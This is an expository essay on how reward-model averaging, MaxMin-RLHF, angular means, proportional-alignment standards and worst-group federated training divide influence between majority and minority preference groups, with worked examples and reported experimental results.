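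$$\tan\psi = \frac{0.2\sin\varphi}{0.8 + 0.2\cos\varphi}$$

and $\varphi$ is the angle between the groups. The minority's share of disputes is $\psi/\varphi$.

| Angle between groups | Pairs in dispute | How far the average turns | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 10.9° | 18% |
| 120° | 67% | 13.9° | 12% |
| 170° | 94% | 3.3° | 2% |

The minority does so badly at 170 degrees because its vector points almost directly against the majority's. It mostly shortens the average vector instead of turning it, and length doesn't affect rankings. Once the groups are more than about 104 degrees apart, moving the minority's vector further from the majority's turns the average back toward the majority's.

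A good defence of averaging is that it always picks the option with the higher total score, counting each person once. Because all the vectors have length 1, everyone's scores also have the same variance, which is what Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mean by equal say. The minority wins the disputed pairs on which the majority's own scores are nearly tied. At 120 degrees, the minority has strong views about those pairs, so the 12% of disputes it wins matter more to it than a random 12% would.

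Ordinary reward models can have the same problem. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and both groups choose with the same consistency. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to their pooled comparisons then gives a reward vector that points in exactly the direction of the average. (At the optimum, the difference vectors weighted by people's actual choices must match those weighted by the predicted choices. By symmetry, each group's choices add up to a vector in that group's own direction, with a length proportional to its share of the data.)

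A more flexible reward model can be worse for the minority. If it fits each comparison separately and each group is unanimous, it predicts an 80/20 split on every disputed pair. The majority's choice then always scores higher, so the minority loses every dispute at any angle.

Feffer and colleagues also considered two alternatives to averaging. Taking the median of each weight separately lets the majority win every dispute, because the majority's weight is always the median. Picking one person at random and using all of that person's weights gives the minority a 20% chance of getting its way, in proportion to its size, but an 80% chance of losing every dispute. They cite the economist's complaint that such methods leave "too much to chance".

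### What the lower bound on mismatch proves

The *MaxMin-RLHF* paper's bound on how badly a pooled reward model fits a group is more general, because it doesn't require each group to be unanimous. It does assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. For group $u$, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\phi^*$ is the pooled model's list of weights on the features, and $\phi_u^*$ is the list that would suit the group. The group's weight in training is $\eta_u$, and $D$ is a limit on the size of the features. The distinctiveness $\epsilon$ is how much further the group is from some comparison group than any other group is. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice rates.

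In the earlier example, 90% of the majority and 30% of the minority preferred output A, so $\epsilon$ is 0.6. The numerator of the bound is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ for the minority and $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ for the majority. These are the 48 and 12 percentage points by which the pooled prediction was off for each group. Dividing by $4D$ turns a gap in predictions into a minimum gap in the reward model's weights.

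The bound is above zero whenever a distinct group has less than all the weight, so a single reward model that doesn't know who is asking can't fit every distinct group perfectly. This doesn't prove that a single model must treat groups unequally. If the two groups have equal weight, the bound is the same for both, and the pooled prediction of 60% is 30 points off for each. The proof also covers only the most distinctive group, because $\epsilon$ may not be positive for the others.

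Chakraborty and colleagues' own experiment supports this reading. They trained reward models on the choices of two groups of simulated users with different tastes, and varied how many users came from each group.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

When the two groups were the same size, accuracy was nearly the same for both. Most of the minority's loss in accuracy had already occurred at a ratio of 2:1, when it still made up a third of users. The majority gained only 6 points in accuracy, while the minority lost 22.

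### A different kind of average

Proportional agreement requires the model to agree at least 20% of the time with a group that makes up 20% of people. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) asked whether any single preference vector, chosen once and used for every decision, can meet this standard for all groups. They measured agreement over all pairs of options, including pairs on which everyone agrees.

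That makes the standard easier to meet than one requiring a fair share of disputes. At 120 degrees, the ordinary average agrees with the 20% minority on 41% of all pairs, about twice the minority's entitlement, even though the minority loses 88% of disputes. The average violates the standard only when the groups are more than about 152 degrees apart. If they are exactly opposed, the average points the same way as the majority's vector and agrees with the minority on no pairs.

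Baharav and colleagues prove that another rule, the angular mean, always meets the standard if differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The ordinary average is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to everyone's vectors. The angular mean instead has the smallest total squared angle:

$$\theta_{\text{ang}} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \alpha_i\, \text{angle}(\theta, \theta_i)^2$$

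where $\alpha_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population. Each person still counts once. The difference is in how quickly the penalty for ignoring someone grows. Straight-line distance on a sphere hardly increases as two vectors approach exact opposition, whereas the angle keeps increasing at the same rate.

With two groups, the angular mean divides the angle between them in proportion to their sizes. A 20% minority therefore wins exactly 20% of disputes at every angle. The effect on agreement over all pairs is as follows:

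| Angle between groups | Minority, ordinary average | Minority, angular mean | Majority, ordinary average | Majority, angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 73% | 73% | 94% | 93% |
| 120° | 41% | 47% | 92% | 87% |
| 170° | 7% | 24% | 98% | 81% |
| 180° | 0% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, the angular mean is never more than $(1-\alpha_i) \times 180$ degrees from group $i$. For a 20% group the limit is 144 degrees, which corresponds to 20% agreement. If the mean were further away, we could move it along the circle through both vectors until it was within the limit on the other side of the group. This would reduce the total squared angle, so the original vector could not have minimized it.

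The drawback of the angular mean is its higher average error. At 170 degrees, the average person disagrees with 30% of the angular mean's rankings, compared with 20% of the ordinary average's.

When the groups are exactly opposed, the minority also gets its share from the pairs that matter least to both groups. Suppose one group wants longer answers, the other wants shorter ones, and neither cares about anything else. No compromise between their vectors exists, so the angular mean turns 36 degrees away from the majority toward a feature nobody cares about, such as the number of headings. The minority then wins 20% of pairs, and in these the answers differ little in length but a lot in headings. If we weight each pair by the gap in length, the minority wins only about 10%.

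### Proportionality within a single decision

A group can get its share of agreement on average over many decisions and still lose everything in some of them. Baharav and colleagues therefore also consider batches, in which the rule ranks several options at once. The strictest version of the standard would give every group its share in every batch. This is impossible when two opposed groups rank two options, because one group must lose.

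Larger batches don't remove the problem. If the options in a batch lie almost on a straight line, any fixed vector ranks them in order along the line or in reverse, so one of two opposed groups gets no agreement. Baharav and colleagues use this to prove that no fixed vector can meet even a weaker standard, measured for the worst-served group in each batch and averaged over batches. Their result holds for every batch size of three or more, even when each group's entitlement is a whole number of pairs.

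The shortfall shrinks as batches grow, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their size. Another rule, Proportional Sequential Borda, avoids it by changing people's weights within the batch. It picks the option with the most points, then lowers the weight of the people who contributed to that option's score, so that others have more say over the next place. This works for ranking a list, but a chatbot usually gives one answer to a question, so a group of its users would mostly have to rely on the long-run average.

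### Tests on real preferences

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on three datasets of real people's preferences. The datasets covered moral dilemmas for self-driving cars (137 people), priorities for kidney transplants (404) and the distribution of donated food (19). The researchers treated each person as a separate group, so someone in the food dataset was entitled to agreement on 1/19 of pairs, or about 5%.

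On the original data, every rule easily met the standard, and the choice of rule made almost no difference. The worst-served person got at least 11 times their entitlement in the food data and over 100 times in the other two datasets. People's vectors were fairly similar, with average angles of 21 to 62 degrees, and the three rules that produce a single vector gave results within 6 degrees of each other.

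The rules performed differently only when the researchers increased disagreement by keeping just the two features that divided people most. The figures below show the worst-served person's long-run agreement divided by their entitlement, so any value below 1 is a violation.

| Rule | Food | Kidneys | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Geometric median | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
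| Angular mean | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Borda count | 1.7 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 5.7 | 76 | 30 |

The ordinary average and the geometric median, which gives every voter the same pull, each violated the standard on two of the three datasets. The Borda count, which ranks options by the points they earn from their places in people's rankings, did better than the angular mean on two datasets. But when the researchers picked small samples of people in sharply opposed clusters, the Borda count often fell below 1, while the angular mean stayed above 1.

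These multiples are of a small baseline. With 404 people, each is entitled to agreement on about 0.25% of pairs, so the angular mean's 3.3 on the kidney data means that the worst-served person agreed with it on less than 1% of pairs. A fifth of the 404 might have very similar views, but unless their vectors are identical, the proof guarantees each of them only 0.25%. Extending the guarantee to groups of people who roughly agree would make it much more useful for real minorities.

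### A share of the outputs

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so another way to share it is to divide its outputs between groups. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, define population-proportional alignment by sorting people according to their favourite output. If a share $w_k$ of people like output $y_k$ best and the model produces it with probability $\pi(y_k)$, the standard requires that

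$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k} \ge \alpha$$

for every output, where $\alpha$ is some positive number up to 1. At $\alpha = 1$, a group of 20% sees its favourite output exactly 20% of the time. Standard RLHF without a penalty fails for every $\alpha$, because even a majority of 50.1% gets its favourite output every time. So does Nash learning, a method that looks for a model whose outputs people prefer at least half the time to those of any other model.

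A perfect score is impossible if developers have only pairwise comparisons, because these don't show which outputs are people's favourites. Suppose half of people rank three outputs A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, but in that case A is nobody's favourite.

Kim and colleagues' method instead uses an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is a given output. Everyone whose favourite is A will choose A in any comparison, so their share can't exceed A's support in its worst comparison. The method calculates this limit for each output and produces outputs in proportion to the limits. With two outputs, the result is exactly proportional. With $M$ outputs, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share, which is a fifth when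 there are ten outputs.

Proportional alignment also conflicts with a popular idea of majority rule. A Condorcet winner is an output that beats each alternative in a majority vote, and many voting theorists think a good rule should always choose it. But if the model always produces the Condorcet winner, people who prefer a different output never get it.

Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off between proportionality and overall preference using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF recommended films that people preferred to a random film 78% of the time, but it gave at least one group none of its share. Their most proportional method gave every group at least 49% of its share, and people preferred its films to a random one 60% of the time. The results for a small language model were less clear. In one test of writing style, every group got at least 50% of its share, compared with 38%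 under DPO, with almost no loss in preference. In a test of expertise, every group got at least 14%, compared with 13% under DPO.

A related standard uses people's full preferences instead of only their favourites. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call it group preference matching. They divide people into subgroups whose preferences each fit a Bradley-Terry model, and work out the output probabilities that match each subgroup's choices. The model should then produce the average of these probabilities, weighted by the subgroups' sizes:

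$$p^* = \sum_k \frac{|U_k|}{|U|}\,p_k^*$$

When everyone has a complete ranking, such a division always exists, and every valid division gives the same answer. A developer therefore doesn't have to decide what the real groups are. Xiao and colleagues prove that standard reward models don't meet this requirement in general, even before tuning increases the majority's advantage.

### A share of the satisfaction

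Dividing outputs can leave everyone less satisfied than a compromise they all like. Suppose 80% of people rank three outputs A, C, B and the other 20% rank them B, C, A, and everyone's satisfaction is 1 with their favourite, 0.9 with C and 0 with their last choice. Perfect proportional alignment never produces C, although everyone would be more satisfied if the model always produced it.

Core stability, which comes from game theory, is meant to rule out outcomes like this. Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, apply it to clients who train a shared model. Let $u_i(\theta)$ be client $i$'s utility, or satisfaction, with model $\theta$, and $w_i$ its weight. A model is core-stable if no set of clients $S$ can find another model $\theta'$ such that

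$$\frac{\sum_{j\in S} w_j}{\sum_j w_j}\,u_i(\theta') \ge u_i(\theta)$$

for all of its members, with at least one strictly better off. In other words, a group can object only if its alternative is still better after we scale it down by the group's share of the weight. A 20% group acting alone can object if it has less than 20% of the best utility it could get from any model. Everyone acting together can object if some other model is better for at least one client and no worse for the rest.

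Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, use a standard based on percentage changes. Utilities $u_i^*$ are proportionally fair if switching to any other achievable utilities $u_i$ would give an average percentage gain of zero or less:

$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{u_i - u_i^*}{u_i^*} \le 0$$

where $p_i$ is the client's weight. If one of two equally weighted clients can gain 2% while the other loses 1%, the current model is not proportionally fair. Small clients benefit from this because a given gain is a larger percentage for someone who has little. Rearranging the inequality shows that a client with a weight of 20% always has at least 20% of its best possible utility.

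Applying these standards to the three outputs gives very different results. The second row samples from the reward model's own probabilities, without any tuning.

| Method | A | B | C | Minority's satisfaction | Majority's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned hard toward a standard reward model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Sampled from that reward model | 66% | 9% | 25% | 0.32 | 0.88 |
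| Perfect proportional alignment | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Proportional fairness | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Group preference matching gives the same result as perfect proportional alignment here, because each group is unanimous. It gives the minority its favourite output more than twice as often as the reward model's probabilities do, yet leaves the minority less satisfied. Core stability allows but doesn't require the model to always choose C. With each group as one client, it also allows a mixture of 78% A and 22% C, which leaves the minority with only its guaranteed 0.2. If C didn't exist, all four standards would require the same 80/20 split between A and B.

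Counting satisfaction helps only if we can measure it, which is difficult when all we have is a loss. Both federated learning papers define utility as a constant $M$ minus the client's loss, and the result depends heavily on $M$. In the answer-length example, the worst possible loss is 1. With $M$ at 1, the proportionally fair setting is 0.30, compared with 0.20 under ordinary training. This lowers the minority's error from 0.64 to 0.48 and raises the majority's from 0.04 to 0.09. With $M$ at 2, the setting is only 0.25, and it approaches 0.20 as $M$ grows.

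A large $M$ can also make core stability useless. With $M$ at 2, the minority has a utility of 1 even if the setting is 0 and it has no influence on the model. That is half of its best possible utility, well above the 20% that core stability guarantees. Chaudhury and colleagues' definition avoids this by putting $M$ just above the client's worst possible loss, but in their experiments they chose one value per dataset from losses they saw during training.

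For large neural networks, the guarantee of core stability is approximate and covers only models similar to the trained one. In one image-recognition test with three clients, training for core stability still raised the worst-served client's utility from 0.25 to 1.63, while the other two lost 4% or less. The clients had different kinds of images but agreed on the correct labels, so they had more room for mutual benefit than groups who want opposite things would have.

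The four standards and proportional agreement can be summarised by what they offer a group of 20%:

| Standard | What a 20% group gets | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional agreement | The model agrees with it on at least 20% of pairs | Long-run average; differences between options point in all directions equally |
| Population-proportional alignment | Its favourite output at least $\alpha \times 20\%$ of the time | $\alpha$ can be well below 1 if there are many outputs |
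| Group preference matching | A 20% weight in the mix of outputs | Needs more than pairwise totals |
| Core stability | At least 20% of its best possible utility | Needs a meaningful zero point for utility |
| Proportional fairness | At least 20% of its best possible utility, and often more | Needs a meaningful zero point for utility |

### Is a proportional share enough?

One objection to proportional agreement is that it still leaves minorities with higher error. If the groups are exactly opposed, the angular mean disagrees with the minority 80% of the time and with the majority 20%. Someone who thinks a model should serve everyone equally well has no reason to accept this fourfold difference just because it matches the sizes of the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues start from the egalitarian principle that society should do as much as possible for whoever is worst off, which would favour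 equal error in this case.

Baharav and colleagues prove that no rule can always give every group more than its proportional share. When two groups are exactly opposed, any decision that agrees with one disagrees with the other, so their rates of agreement always add up to 100%. Chaudhury and colleagues give a similar example for core stability, in which each client wants a different model and their utilities always add up to 1. The share is only a minimum, however. Groups that are 60 degrees apart agree on most things, and the minority then agrees with the angular mean on 73% of pairs.

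This reply is weaker than it looks, because a rule that promised each of the two groups 50% would also add up to 100%. The total therefore doesn't settle whether to divide agreement by population or equally between groups. The case for dividing it by population is that each person counts once. Moving from 20% and 80% agreement to 50% each would raise agreement by 30 points for each member of the minority and lower it by 30 points for four times as many people. Average error would rise from 32% to 50%. In the model with preference vectors, the equal rule would have to rank outputs entirely by features that neither group cares about.

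Chaudhury and colleagues have another argument, which is that equal error gives too much influence to groups that are hard to satisfy. Suppose one model has losses of 1, 1 and 1,000 for three groups, and another has losses of 10, 10 and 900. Training for the worst-served group picks the second model, which makes two groups' losses ten times as large in order to reduce the third's by a tenth. If the third group's loss is high because its data is full of noise, that is a bad exchange. Core stability would reject the second model, provided that $M$ is set separately for each group. (With one large $M$ for everyone, a loss of 10 hardly differs from a loss of 1, and the objection from the first two groups fails.)

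But a high loss can also mean that the model has neglected what a group wants. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know the noise floor, which is hard to measure.

Counting people also avoids the problem with counting groups in the answer-length example, where splitting the majority in two changed the result. The angular mean stays the same however we divide people into groups.

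## What does training for equal error do to influence?

Training for equal error shifts influence toward whichever group the model serves worst. With two groups, the result can be the same as giving each group equal weight, so that each member of a small minority counts several times as much as a member of the majority. With more groups, some can lose all their influence at the margin. If one group's answers are noisier than another's, training can also move the model toward the noisier group without justification.

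### Training for the worst-served group

Exactly equal error is often impossible. No number of paragraphs is equally far from 0, 1 and 10, so a chatbot with one setting can't give the three groups that want those lengths the same error. Worst-group training has a related aim that a developer can always pursue, which is to make the highest group error as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_g E_g(\theta)$$

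One way to do this is to change the groups' weights during training. The developer starts with equal weights, trains the model for a while and measures each group's loss. They then multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows with its loss, rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and repeat. Suppose that the factor is $e^{\text{loss}/100}$ and that the model reaches the best setting for the current weights in every round:

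| Round | Weights (groups at 0, 1, 10) | Setting | Errors (groups at 0, 1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.67 | 13.4, 7.1, 40.1 |
| 2 | 0.31, 0.29, 0.40 | 4.31 | 18.6, 11.0, 32.3 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.26, 0.44 | 4.71 | 22.1, 13.7, 28.0 |
| Eventually | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 5 | 25, 16, 25 |

The group that wants 10 gains weight at first because its error is by far the highest. As its error approaches that of the group that wants 0, only the middle group's error is clearly lower. The middle group's weight then shrinks by about 9% a round relative to the others', until it has almost none.

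The final setting is halfway between the lowest and highest ideals, so the outer groups have a responsiveness of one half each and the middle group, which had all the responsiveness under the median, has none. The middle group could want anything from 0 to 10 paragraphs without changing the result. Its error also rises from 7.1 to 16 as the setting moves toward the group that wants 10.

The rule is still formally equal, because swapping any two groups' data leaves the setting at 5. The middle group could also change the setting by becoming one of the extremes. If it wanted 12 paragraphs, the setting would rise to 6. But small changes in what a moderate group wants don't affect the setting, however many people belong to the group.

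With equal weights per group, splitting a group in two changes the result. Worst-group training fixes this problem, because two groups that both want 0 paragraphs have the same error, so counting them separately makes no difference. But group size has no effect either. If a single person who wants 16 paragraphs counts as a group, the setting moves from 5 to 8.

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh introduced an early version for federated learning, called agnostic federated learning, in 2019. As Carey and Wu (2025) explain in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, it trains the shared model to do well on any mixture of the clients' data, instead of just the actual mixture. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the clients' losses, so the hardest mixture consists entirely of data from the client with the highest loss. Training for every mixture is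 therefore the same as training for the worst-served client.

### Between the average and the worst group

A method called q-FFL lets a developer choose a point between ordinary training and worst-group training. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, adapted it from ways of sharing capacity among the users of a wireless network. If group $g$ has a share $p_g$ of the data and a loss of $L_g$, training minimises

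$$\sum_g \frac{p_g}{q+1}\, L_g^{\,q+1}$$

The slope of each term is the slope of the group's loss times a weight, $p_g L_g^{\,q}$, which is the group's share of the data multiplied by its loss to the power $q$. Setting $q$ to 0 gives ordinary training, while at $q = 1$ doubling a group's loss doubles its weight. As $q$ grows, the group with the highest loss dominates, and the method approaches worst-group training.

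In the answer-length example, where 80% of people want 0 and 20% want 1, the setting $m$ satisfies $\left(\frac{m}{1-m}\right)^{2q+1} = \frac{1}{4}$. This gives:

| $q$ | Setting | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error per person | Weight of a minority member relative to a majority member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2.5 |
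| 5 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 3.5 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |

The minority's responsiveness equals the setting in each row, so it rises from a fifth to a half. In the limit, the result is the same as weighting the groups equally. Even a minority of 1% would then get a setting of 0.5, and each of its members would count 99 times as much as a member of the majority.

Small values of $q$ already have much of this effect. In the example with three groups, raising $q$ from 0 to 1 moves the setting from 3.67 to 4.67 and reduces the middle group's responsiveness from 0.33 to 0.21.

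Li and colleagues tested the method on tasks with correct answers, where groups have more room to gain together. On data from a network of sensors that classify vehicles, setting $q$ to 5 raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of devices from 43% to 70%. Accuracy for the best-served tenth fell by less than 2 points, and the average stayed at about 87%. A test with photographs of clothes, in which each type of garment was a group, shows more of a conflict:

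| Method | Shirts | Pullovers | T-shirts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 78.8% |
| Agnostic federated learning | 71.4% | 81.0% | 82.1% | 77.8% |
| q-FFL, larger $q$ | 74.7% | 77.9% | 78.7% | 77.1% |

In theory, agnostic federated learning should do best on shirts, because it is the limit that q-FFL approaches. Its results varied much more between runs, which suggests that its objective is harder to optimise.

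Li and colleagues also compared q-FFL with giving each device equal weight. Equal weights tended to produce more uniform accuracy on the training data, but q-FFL produced more uniform accuracy on new data. They suggest that fixed equal weights make the model overfit to devices with very little data, whereas q-FFL reduces a device's weight once its loss is small. If that is right, a developer who wants equal error on new data has a reason to prefer weights that depend on loss, even when all the groups count equally to begin with.

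### When a group's error is mostly noise

Worst-group training doesn't distinguish a group that the model neglects from a group whose members disagree with each other. Suppose two groups have equal weight. Everyone in the first wants a setting of 0. People in the second want 1 on average, but their answers vary enough to give the group a noise floor of 0.5. Ordinary training produces a setting of 0.5, equally far from what each group wants on average. The raw errors are then 0.25 for the first group and 0.75 for the second.

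Equalising them requires a setting at which

$$m^2 = (1-m)^2 + 0.5$$

The solution is 0.75, where both groups have an error of 0.5625. But almost all of the second group's error is noise. Its excess error is only 0.0625, while the first group's is 0.5625, nine times as large. If the noise floor were 1 or more, the setting would be 1, and the first group would get nothing it wants.

The measures of influence also give different results. To produce a setting of 0.75 by weighting, a developer would have to give the noisy group a weight of 0.75, so by that measure it has three times the influence of the other group. Its responsiveness, however, is only 0.25. If the noisy group's ideal rises by 0.1, the setting rises by about 0.03, compared with about 0.08 for the same rise in the other group's ideal. This happens because squared error changes fastest for a group that is already far from the setting,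 so a small change in that group's ideal has a larger effect on the difference between the two errors. The noisy group gets a setting close to its average wish without having more say over it.

The usual remedy would be to minimize the highest excess error, by subtracting each group's noise floor from its loss before comparing the groups. In the example, this returns the setting to 0.5, with an excess error of 0.25 for each group. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the floor. If a developer overestimates the second group's floor by 0.2, the setting falls to 0.4. That mistake is especially likely if the group contains subgroups that the developer doesn't know about.

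It isn't obvious that noise should always lower a group's claim to influence. Carey and Wu estimate how much of each client's uncertainty comes from its data and would remain even with a better model. They use this estimate to set clients' weights, but argue that it can serve opposite purposes. Noisy data, like the small datasets of some hospitals in Donahue and Kleinberg, can be a sign of poverty, which calls for help, or of low effort. Neither explanation seems right for preference data that is noisy because people disagree.

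### Raising the lowest reward

Some methods compare how much reward each group gets, instead of comparing losses. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed as an alternative to using a single reward model, has two stages. The first sorts people into groups by their choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The second stage tunes the language model. At each step, the developer calculates the average reward that each group's reward model gives to the current outputs, then updates the language model to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average.

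This assumes that rewards from different reward models are comparable, which preference data can't establish. Suppose group 1 scores output A at 1 and output B at 0, while group 2 scores them the other way round. If we ignore the penalty for departing from the original model, the lower of the two groups' average rewards is highest when the chatbot gives each output half the time. Now add 1 to both of group 2's scores. Every predicted preference stays the same, because only the gap between scores matters. But group 2's average reward is now at least 1 and group 1's is at most 1, so the lower average is highest when the chatbot always gives A.

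Scoring each group's least favourite output at 0 can make the groups comparable, but it creates another problem. Suppose group 1 scores A at 1 and B at 0 as before, and group 2 scores A at 0 and B at 0.1. Group 2 barely prefers B, since a gap of 0.1 means its members choose B about 52% of the time. Maximising the lowest reward still means giving B 91% of the time, which leaves both groups with a reward of 0.09. As in the example with noise, the group with the less definite preference largely gets its way.

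If training instead targets the largest shortfall between a group's reward and the best reward that group could have had, the chatbot gives A 91% of the time. Targeting shortfalls has the same logic as targeting excess error, but people with mild preferences then rarely get what they want.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, derive a more general link between low reward and indefinite preferences. In their analysis, if each group had its own chatbot, tuned using only that group's reward model, the chatbot for the group with the lowest reward would spread its answers most evenly over the possible outputs. They acknowledge that preference data determines each group's reward only up to an added constant, and they restrict the form of the reward models so that groups can be compared. The result depends on that restriction, because adding a constant to one group's reward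 can change which group is lowest without changing how any chatbot spreads its answers.

### Results for language models

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried their method on GPT-2, an early language model, using film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated people preferred positive reviews and one fifth preferred short ones. The model tuned with a single reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while the one tuned with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The two groups' preferences didn't conflict, so the minority could gain without much loss to the majority.

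In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, an open language model, GPT-4 played the part of users with different tastes. The researchers used three pairs of groups and compared the tuned models with the original on 50 prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging from each group's point of view, preferred the tuned model:

| Pair | Group | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, groups equal in size | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
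|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 1 | Second | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| 2 | First | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| 2 | Second | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | First | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| 3 | Second | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did much better for the second group than a reward model trained mostly on the first group's choices. But it learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the single reward model trained on the same mix. Its advantage over that model was 3 points or less in five of the six cases. With 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so ordinary training on balanced data may have worked about as well.

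*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO to several groups. Its method avoids the problem of comparing rewards, because its losses depend only on gaps between outputs. (The method is also called GRPO, but is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of that name.) Each step draws one comparison, raises the weight of the group it came from by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights, and updates the model in proportion to the group's new weight. The method also divides by the amount of data from the group, so that small groups don't lose out because their comparisons come up less often.

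In simulations with two groups, Ramesh and colleagues compared their new method with ordinary training and with giving each group equal total weight. When the groups differed only in size, equal weighting came fairly close to the new method. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, equal weighting made no difference because the groups already had equal total weight. The new method still lowered the worst group's loss. They note that it has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn.

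They then trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country's most popular answer as the preferred output. The method reduced both the highest loss of any country and the gap between countries by giving more weight to two countries whose answers the model had predicted poorly before this training. Each prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each. Giving one country more weight therefore didn't have to disadvantage another, as it does when everyone gets the same chatbot.

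### Very small minorities

Even with a high weight, a group won't get what it wants unless the developer knows what that is. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward model from that group's data alone, so a very small group gets an unreliable one. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the test with film reviews for minorities of different sizes, the minority did about as well as the majority only when it made up roughly 20% of people.

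The paper's own method, SharedRep-RLHF, splits the reward model into two parts. One part learns from everyone's data which features matter to people in general. The other gives each group its own weights on those features, so a small group's data only has to determine a few weights instead of a whole reward model. The table shows how well the outputs matched the minority's preferences. With perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences, max-min training scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on maths.

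| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

In the maths test, the majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority mostly wanted the chatbot to ask guiding questions. SharedRep-RLHF was much better for the smallest minorities but slightly worse for minorities of 15% and 20%. This may be because the majority supplies most of the data that determines the shared features. If so, the minority gets a more reliable reward model, but one that the majority has partly shaped. Once the minority has enough data of its own, the added reliability may no longer make up for the majority's influence.

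### Averaging as a rival

In federated versions of RLHF, each group scores the language model's outputs and a central server combines the scores into one reward. The simplest method is to average them. If each group is a country, averaging gives every country equal influence whatever its population. Comparing averaging with rules that favour the worst-served country is therefore close to comparing equal influence by group with training for equal error.

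Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared four rules for combining countries' scores: the average, the minimum, the maximum, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries with low scores in the past. They trained Gemma-2-2B to predict how people in different countries would answer survey questions, without telling it which country to predict. In one task, the model ranked the possible answers and earned points for putting them in the same positions as a country's own ranking. These were the results, with 1 as the best possible score:

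| Rule | Average score | Worst-served country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Averaging did best for the worst-served country. (The paper's text gives the adaptive rule's worst-country score as 0.61, but according to its own table, that is the rule's average score.)

In another task, the model predicted the share of people who would choose each answer. Here the adaptive rule often gave almost the same results as averaging, partly because it switches to a plain average whenever an index of similarity between the countries' scores reaches 0.9. For two of the measures used as rewards, the index was already 0.97 or higher before this stage of training, so the adaptive weights probably had little or no effect.

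The minimum rule may have done badly because it takes the lowest score on each question separately. Suppose one kind of output always scores 0.9 with one group and 0.5 with the other, and each group gets the lower score on half the questions. Another kind always scores 0.6 with both. The minimum rule picks the second kind every time, although both groups would average 0.7 with the first. Worst-group training in the usual sense compares each group's average over many questions, so it would pick the first.

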